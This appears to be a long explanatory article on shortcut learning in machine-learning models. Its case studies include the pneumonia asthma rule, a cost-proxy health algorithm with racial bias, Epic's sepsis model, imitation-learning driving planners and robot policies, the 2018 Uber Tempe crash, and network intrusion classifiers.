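In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

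The reason was an if-then rule that another program had learned from the same kind of data, in a form people could read. Under this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team's doctors, when asked, thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

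The rule described patients who got the usual care, but an admission decision changes that care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if the hospital admits them and 20% would die at home. The average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. A model trained on past records gives an asthma patient a 5% risk, which is below average, so the hospital sends the patient home, where the risk is 20%. If doctors had admitted nearly every asthma patient, the records would contain almost no examples of what happens to those who aren't admitted. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomizing patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical.

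Unlike a hospital tag, asthma affects the risk of death. The model gets the direction of this effect wrong only for the decision the hospital wants to make. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. As with chest drains, a test at a second hospital would probably miss the problem, since doctors there would treat these patients the same way.

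What exposed it was a model that people could read. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues showed that such a model need not be less accurate. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. Their model calculates risk by addition:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + ten terms for pairs of facts

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Each f is a separate curve that a doctor can inspect. The curve for age adds about 0.35 to the log-odds at age 86 and subtracts 0.27 below age 50, so a patient whose other scores are all zero has a predicted risk of about 15% at 86 and 8.5% at 40. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and the 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

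The asthma curve again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can set the curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might work less well, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 facts.

The researchers found similar problems in the other curves that the 1990s team had not recognized. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not checked. A missing result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also lowered the predicted risk. The database stored missing results as zero, and doctors had probably not ordered the test for patients who seemed healthy.

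Caruana and colleagues report no harm to patients from the asthma rule, because the project kept the neural networks out of its clinical trial. The team knew how to correct the networks for asthma but worried about errors it could not see, such as predicting a lower risk for pregnant women because they also get aggressive treatment. On one dataset, avoiding the networks lowered AUC by 0.09. Because the simpler program had learned the asthma rule, Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had too. They did not estimate how many deaths the rule might have caused.

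### Predicting cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a model, already in use across the United States, that treated the care patients received as a measure of the care they needed. Health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The paper did not name the developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

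The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race, to predict their medical spending in the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the program, and prompted doctors to consider it for other patients above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3% before rounding. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

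Yet the scores predicted spending accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Although everyone in the study had insurance, the researchers suggest that poverty, distance from care, mistrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients get.

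The failure here was in the proxy label, which used spending to stand in for need, and not a shortcut in the inputs, which still predicted spending as the developers intended. A model that predicted everyone's spending perfectly would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whose care cost more, and removing inputs would not fix this. In an outside evaluation, the Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

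To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

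A simulation produced a larger effect by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

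Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each percentile of the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients predicted to have the most illness within each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9%.

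According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. The study measured who qualified for extra care, not what happened to the patients who missed out, and it assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from that care.

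### Doctors' suspicions in the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to detect sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use a tool from Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The tool's original version is a form of logistic regression that updates each patient's sepsis score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour.

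In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). It caught the other 843, but 660 of those patients got timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves 183 patients for whom a warning might have changed the treatment, or one for every 38 flagged stays. The researchers excluded stays on units where the alerts were switched on, so these figures describe the workload the model would have created, not one that staff experienced.

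Epic had reported much better results, partly because it had defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. A model tested against such a definition scores well if it predicts what doctors will do, much as the cost model scored well by predicting spending.

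A model's inputs can also reflect doctors' behavior. Suppose a patient becomes confused and starts breathing fast. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The orders enter the record before either result comes back. In past records, orders like these often came shortly before sepsis, so a model with access to them can raise its score based on the orders alone. Antibiotics, which were among the Epic model's inputs, can have the same effect. The resulting alert goes to a doctor who is already treating the patient.

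Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. Unlike ordinary leaked data, the order is available when the model makes its prediction, but it comes too late to be useful. To measure the effect, they scored the Epic model on 77,582 stays at Michigan and varied which predictions counted. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had begun to act.

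| Predictions that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors began to act before the patient met the formal criteria. When only predictions made before doctors acted are counted, the model did no better than guessing.

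But earlier predictions are also harder. The median record held 22 orders when doctors began to act and 79 when the patient met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's drop might have come from predicting earlier. Controlling for the orders changed the accuracy, which makes this a demonstrated shortcut, but how much it contributed is uncertain.

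The researchers' use of each patient's highest score may also have contributed. A patient whose doctor quickly ordered a blood culture had fewer scores, and so fewer chances of a high one, than a patient who stayed for days without an order. That could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model had some skill.

Blood cultures seem to matter most. The AUC was 0.53 using only predictions made before a culture order, and the researchers note that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The AUC was 0.61 using only predictions made before an order for fluids. But doctors ordered fluids for fewer than a third of sepsis patients, and usually later, so that cutoff removed less of the data.

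Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could tire staff, encourage unnecessary antibiotics and draw attention away from other patients, but they did not measure any of these effects. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. This claim is compatible with the Michigan results, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still prompt a busy ward to act sooner. Testing that requires studies that compare care with and without the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite one, by Burgin and colleagues, that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

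### Epic's revised model

Epic had released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. The new version is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition, instead of Epic's earlier definition. Its inputs still include medications and procedures, so it could also pick up signs of what doctors suspect.

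Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold for each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column below gives the number of alerts staff would have to handle or silence for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

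| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before doctors acted | Median warning before doctors acted | Alerts per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 21 |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site, and its AUC barely fell when the researchers counted only predictions from before doctors had acted. This is good evidence that it relies much less on doctors' orders. The workload is still heavy, however. The results also exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

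However, the target still depends partly on doctors' decisions. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis no doctor ever recognized, that would count as a false alarm, even though a warning could help such a patient most. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which could then help confirm the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that the effect was small.

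The time when a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria may also be too late a benchmark. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model could therefore flag sepsis several hours before that onset time and still be slower than a doctor. Wong, Currey and colleagues did compare the new version with the first orders doctors placed, but they did not measure its effect on deaths or other outcomes.

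## Have driving systems and robots failed because of learned shortcuts?

Researchers have demonstrated learned shortcuts in planning software, simulated cars and real robot arms, but there is much less evidence of them from actual crashes. A driving model trained on recordings of human drivers can score well by following what the driver has just done, which the recordings show along with the road ahead, much as a sepsis model can score well by following doctors' orders. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, federal investigators attributed the crash mainly to a distracted operator and the company's poor safety practices, not to a learned shortcut.

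### Copying the driver

Imitation learning trains a model on demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, developers record what an expert saw and did at each moment, then train a model to predict the action from the observation. Developers don't have to write rules for traffic lights or cyclists, and ordinary cars can supply the data.

Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. In an invented example, a recording has ten frames per second and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The driver's action changes in only two of each minute's 600 frames, when braking starts and when it stops. A model that repeats the driver's previous action is right on the other 598, or 99.7%. When this model drives the car, it starts out not braking and keeps repeating its own previous action, so it never brakes.

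*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model is trained on images of the windshield and dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings of an expert driver well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the model has no cue to start braking. This error, in which a model treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

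The brake light example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments on simple control tasks and video games. They trained networks on the same demonstrations, identical except that some received the previous action as an extra input. In the video games, this was a small number on the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out demonstrations better but played the game worse. Because the number was the only difference between the networks, the result demonstrates a shortcut.

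More information can therefore make a driving model worse. De Haan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a model the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out demonstrations but increased the average number of interventions from 1.30 to 2.94 and collisions from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied widely, and a car's path contains more than its last action, so this is weaker evidence than the Pong result. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this kind of failure the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

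### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues reported a related failure in the CARLA driving simulator. Their model received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". It sometimes stopped, at a red light for example, and didn't start again, which they called the inertia problem. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so low speed predicts no acceleration.

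Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the test drives that failed because the car sat still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and the 10-hour models did best in most scenarios. The researchers explain that extra hours of driving mostly repeat the same routine behavior, while the rare events that would teach a car when to move off accumulate slowly.

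As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues about whether the car should be moving. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

By the strict standard, the inertia problem is a suspected shortcut. Reliance on speed would produce this symptom, but the researchers did not change a stopped car's speed reading to see whether the car would start moving. Learning to estimate speed could also have helped the network in other ways. The random seed also affected the models' behavior, as D'Amour and colleagues found in other fields. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one was prone to rear-end collisions and the other often stopped when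 there was no danger.

### Planning with the cameras off

Newer planners use images from several cameras to predict the car's path for the next few seconds. Developers have often tested them on nuScenes, a collection of real recorded drives, by measuring how far the predicted path is from the one the human driver took. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Ego-MLP, without camera images. Its only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle (heading), plus a driving command.

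Ego-MLP's average error was 0.35 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two leading camera-based planners that also received data on the car's own motion. Collision rates were similar too, at 0.37% for both Ego-MLP and UniAD and 0.33% for VAD. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight ahead, when continuing as before is usually correct.

The good score of a network without camera input shows that a shortcut was available, as the text-only model's score did for questions about X-rays. Li and colleagues changed VAD's inputs one at a time to find out whether this planner, which has cameras, used the shortcut.

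| Change to VAD's input | Average path error | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its path error grew by only 9 centimeters. A version that received normal images, but whose planning stage didn't receive the car's own motion, had an error of 0.72 meters. Blank images also increased collisions by more than half and road-edge crossings by half, so the cameras were contributing something. Li and colleagues describe the effect of blank images on planning as minor, which is fair only for the path error.

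The planner's sensitivity to speed is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because where a car will be in three seconds does depend on its speed. A good planner given a false speed would also plan a different path. Speed is relevant to driving, unlike a hospital tag, which has no bearing on whether a patient has pneumonia. The fault is that the planner made so little use of the road, as the results with blank images show directly.

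The choice of measure also helped to hide the problem. Li and colleagues introduced a road-edge measure, on which Ego-MLP did worse than UniAD, with 2.93% of its paths crossing the edge compared with 1.59%. This measure also misses some failures, because a planner that treats the car as parked will hardly ever leave the road.

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut partly to the design of these planners, which gives the planning stage direct access to data on the car's motion, so it can skip the harder task of interpreting the scene.

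### Why replayed recordings hide the shortcut

Tests on recorded drives are "open loop", meaning the model's output doesn't affect what it sees next. When the human driver in a recording brakes for a pedestrian, the recorded speed starts to fall, and a model that extrapolates from speed predicts that the car will keep slowing. The prediction is a fraction of a second late, but the delay has little effect on the test result because the next frame comes from the human's drive, in which the car has already slowed. The model gets the human's reaction to the pedestrian through the speed reading.

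In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls the car. No human has braked, so the speed doesn't fall, and a model that brakes only after the speed falls will hit the pedestrian. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes low error on recordings combined with poor performance in control as the mark of causal confusion.

Poor closed-loop performance also has other causes. Even a model that uses the right cues makes small steering errors, which can add up until the car is somewhere the expert never went. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap between the two kinds of test to causal confusion, but the gap alone isn't enough evidence for that. The paper's method, which aims to reduce the confusion, succeeded in 48.64% of closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated routes.

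Closed-loop testing is also usually done in simulation, because testing whether a car will brake is dangerous on a public street. Simulated traffic and camera images differ from real ones, which is one reason developers kept using recordings.

### Traffic cones and painted walls

In a simulator, researchers can move one object without changing anything else. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner that receives the exact positions of nearby objects instead of camera images. The planner learned to imitate a rule-based program that drives well because it has access to the simulator's internal data. On Bench2Drive, the planner's driving score was 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the program.

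The researchers then altered a scene in which roadworks block the car's lane. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still steered around an obstacle that was no longer in its way. It also changed its path when the roadworks stood to the right of its lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in the lane, the planner failed to react. It had learned a fixed maneuver that the cones triggered wherever they stood. These scenes show that the planner uses a shortcut, but not how often this causes errors.

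Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the training data, which contained few kinds of obstacle and nearly identical lane changes. The teaching program can also add false cues. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out that such programs react to cars and pedestrians that the learner's sensors can't detect. If the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the learner gets an example of braking with no visible cause and may link the braking to whatever else is in view.

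The cone experiment involved only one planner. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models on 100 pairs of simulated routes. Each pair had the same road and traffic, but one route contained a familiar situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Success rates on the altered routes were on average 22.8% lower than on the familiar ones. The table shows the four strongest models and the rule-based program.

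| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | Internal simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The worst failures came when a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. In one case, SimLingo planned a path along the printed road. TransFuser++ failed too, even though it has lidar, which measures distance with laser light and returns the same shape whatever is printed on the wall. In another scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

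Not all of these results are evidence of shortcuts. When trucks or hay bales block both lanes, the right response is to stop and wait. The training data rarely showed this, so a model may fail to do it without relying on any false cue. The rule-based program's high score shows that the altered routes are drivable, but the researchers had extended the program to handle them, so the routes may be harder for a model seeing them for the first time. The clearest tests of a shortcut are scenes in which the car's driving shouldn't change, such as one with a cone in the next lane.

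Adding a language model did not reliably help, though many developers hope it will bring some common sense. The success rate of SimLingo, which uses one, fell by 30.6%, more than the average. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it remains unclear whether language models have improved driving through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts in the language.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

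General-purpose robot policies are models that control a robot arm based on a camera image and a written instruction. Developers train them on demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. Each laboratory has its own camera angle, table and set of tasks, so a policy can learn to identify the task from the background instead of the instruction.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million demonstrations. In a simulator, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part.

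They then reproduced the problem with a real robot arm. They further trained a pretrained policy called π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera angle A with one instruction and the other pairing angle B with a second. When they combined angle A with the second instruction, the arm carried out the first. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with swapped pairings. After the researchers added demonstrations of a third task filmed from both angles, the success rate rose to 75% and the arm stopped using the camera angle to choose its task.

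Xing and colleagues also give a formula for how strongly the angle and the task are linked when two laboratories have no angles or tasks in common:

strength of link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total entropy, or variety, of the tasks and angles within the two laboratories. A single possible value has an entropy of 0 bits, and four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. If each laboratory has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. If each has four tasks and four angles, C is 8 and the strength drops to one third. Even then, the angle reveals which laboratory the robot is in and so rules out half the tasks. Breaking the link requires overlap, which the third task provided. Some kinds of variety can even make a policy worse. In a simulated experiment, increasing the number of angles from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own angle cut one policy's success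 on new pairings to zero.

Standard tests can miss this if the scene reveals the instruction. On LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still completed 26.25% of the tasks on average. It completed 43.4% in the LIBERO-Object part but only 2.2% in LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share the same scene and the picture can't reveal which one to do. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes the same weakness in terms of entropy. Once the scene is known, the instruction adds almost no information, so training does little to make the policy use it.

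*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a new target object, so that it conflicted with the scene. In nearly all trials, the policies still went for the original object, which demonstrates a shortcut, as the swapped camera angles did. A lower score on altered tests is weaker evidence. *APT* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.1% of standard LIBERO tasks, 77.6% with altered instructions and 63.1% when the robot starts in a different position, but the new starting position may simply make the tasks harder.

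### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighboring lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

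The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay out of worry about false alarms. By then, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 mph. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down toward her phone for most of the previous six seconds.

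| What went wrong | Kind of cause |
|---|---|
| The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Design assumption, according to the NTSB; a learned false cue is possible but unproven |
| It discarded her past positions whenever her classification changed | Design assumption |
| It delayed braking for a second and did not brake hard to soften the impact | Design assumption |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | Company decision |
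| The operator was not watching the road | Human oversight failure |

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and did not list a learned spurious correlation among the contributing factors, which were Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The crosswalk is the nearest thing to a false cue in the NTSB's account. The agency says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design did not allow for jaywalkers. This rule would be a shortcut if the software had learned it from training data, since a person is a pedestrian wherever she crosses, but the NTSB presents it as a design limit. The recorded data show how the software classified her at each moment but not which features it relied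 on. To find out whether it used a shortcut, someone would have to rerun it on altered sensor data, for example with the bicycle removed or a crosswalk added.

Herzberg's death did not depend on whether Uber's system had learned a shortcut. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements and found that its own emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changes. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the revised version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, and it doesn't show which change would have saved her, because Uber had made several at once.

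The crash of one test car in 2018 isn't enough to establish whether shortcuts have caused accidents in other automated vehicles. Uber's software detected objects, classified them and predicted their paths in separate steps, so the NTSB could trace the error from one step to the next. A model that goes straight from camera images to steering may have no intermediate outputs to trace. Investigators would then have to change the scene and rerun the model, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with the traffic cones.

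## What do network intrusion and traffic classifiers learn from laboratory data?

Models trained to detect network attacks have instead learned to recognize the machine that staged the attack, the dates researchers recorded it, or how long the attacking tool kept its connection open. These shortcuts are easier to test for than those in a crashed car's software, because researchers can edit recorded traffic byte by byte and rerun the model.

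### How researchers stage an attack

Computers send data in packets. Each packet starts with headers, which include the IP addresses of the sender and recipient and the port numbers that identify the program or service at each end. A flow is the series of packets that make up one connection. Intrusion detectors sort packets or flows into normal traffic and various types of attack. Traffic classifiers do related tasks, such as identifying the application that produced encrypted traffic without decrypting it.

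*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) explains that real traffic is hard to obtain because recordings expose users' private communications and companies' confidential information, and labeling them takes specialist knowledge. So researchers often build a small network, generate ordinary traffic on it, attack it with known tools and record everything. They can label the attacks reliably because they know when each one happened and which machine it came from, but this also means that the time and the machine predict the label.

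CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, contains strong cues of this kind. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) report that one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. The dataset's creators also recorded the attacks one type at a time, on different dates from the dedicated normal traffic.

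A subtler cue is the time-to-live value, or TTL, a counter in each packet that every router on its path reduces by one. Its starting value depends on the operating system. In CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset with 13 kinds of attack, the attacks came from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64, while the denial-of-service flood came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128. A model can use these values to sort the traffic without learning anything about attacks.

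### A readable copy of the model

Caruana and colleagues exposed the asthma rule by using a model that people could read. Jacobs and colleagues wanted to inspect models that people can't read, so they wrote a program called Trustee that builds a readable imitation. The imitation is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the destination port 21 or lower?" Trustee works as follows:

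1. It runs the original model on the training data and records the model's answers.
2. It draws a random sample of the data (the researchers suggest 30%), sets part of the sample aside, and trains a tree on the rest to predict the model's answers.
3. It tests the tree on the part it set aside. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, it adds another copy of that example, with the model's answer, to the data for later trees.
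4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest match to the model.
5. It prunes that tree to the branches that handle the most examples, usually about ten.
6. It repeats the whole process about ten times and keeps the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity is different from accuracy, since a faithful tree also copies the model's mistakes. The last step protects against a tree that reflects an unusual sample. When the researchers ran Trustee 50 times on one model without this step, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

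An expert then has to interpret the tree. If three or four fields are enough to reproduce a complex model, the model may have found a shortcut, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that the task may just be easy. A more basic problem is that when several cues in the data indicate the same answer, the tree and the original model may rely on different ones. The researchers therefore tested what each tree suggested on altered or new traffic, and the results sometimes contradicted the tree.

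### The missing header in the VPN data

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. One published neural network used the first 784 bytes of each recorded session to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic almost perfectly on the public ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset.

Trustee reproduced all of the network's outputs on the test data with a decision tree that checked only three bytes, at positions 43, 47 and 49. None of them was related to VPNs. The non-VPN recordings all contained an Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked this header, so the rest of their data began earlier. In most VPN samples, byte 49 held the transport protocol code, 6 or 17. In the other samples, it held part of the sender's hardware address, usually a larger number.

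Jacobs and colleagues then altered parts of the test data and measured the network's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect score is 1.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes had no effect, so the network did not depend on them, even though the tree had matched the network perfectly. The network could use other bytes that the missing header had also displaced. When the researchers randomized the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, the network did about as well as a coin flip. This shows that it relied on the start of the recording, which is mostly file metadata and headers. The exact scores are less informative because random bytes, like a blacked-out hospital tag, are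 unlike the model's training data, and the widest randomized range may include some useful information.

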